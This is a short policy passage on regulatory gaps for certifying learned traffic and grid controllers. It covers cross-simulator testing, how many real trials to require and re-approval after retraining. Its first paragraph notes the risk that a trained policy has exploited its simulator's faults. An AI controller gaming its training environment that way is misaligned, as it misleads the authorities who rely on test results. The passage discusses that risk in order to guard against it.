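No rule requires suppliers of learned traffic or grid controllers to test a policy in a different simulator from the one it was trained in. Neither GEH limits nor NERC's validation standard addresses the risk that a policy trained in a simulator has exploited that simulator's faults.

No rule specifies how many real trials must accompany the simulated ones, or how to combine their results. Researchers have proposed statistical approval methods, but these have no official status for these controllers. Suppliers and authorities would also have to decide for themselves how long to wait for drivers to adapt before measuring the result.

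The most awkward omission is how to handle changes after approval. Vehicle manufacturers must keep a record of each simulator version they use as evidence, but a city may retrain its signal policy every few months as traffic changes. Repeating the whole assessment each time would be expensive, but without any assessment the city would be using an untested policy. One workable compromise would be for the authority to approve a fixed set of tests and thresholds once, and require each retrained version to pass them before it controls the signals.
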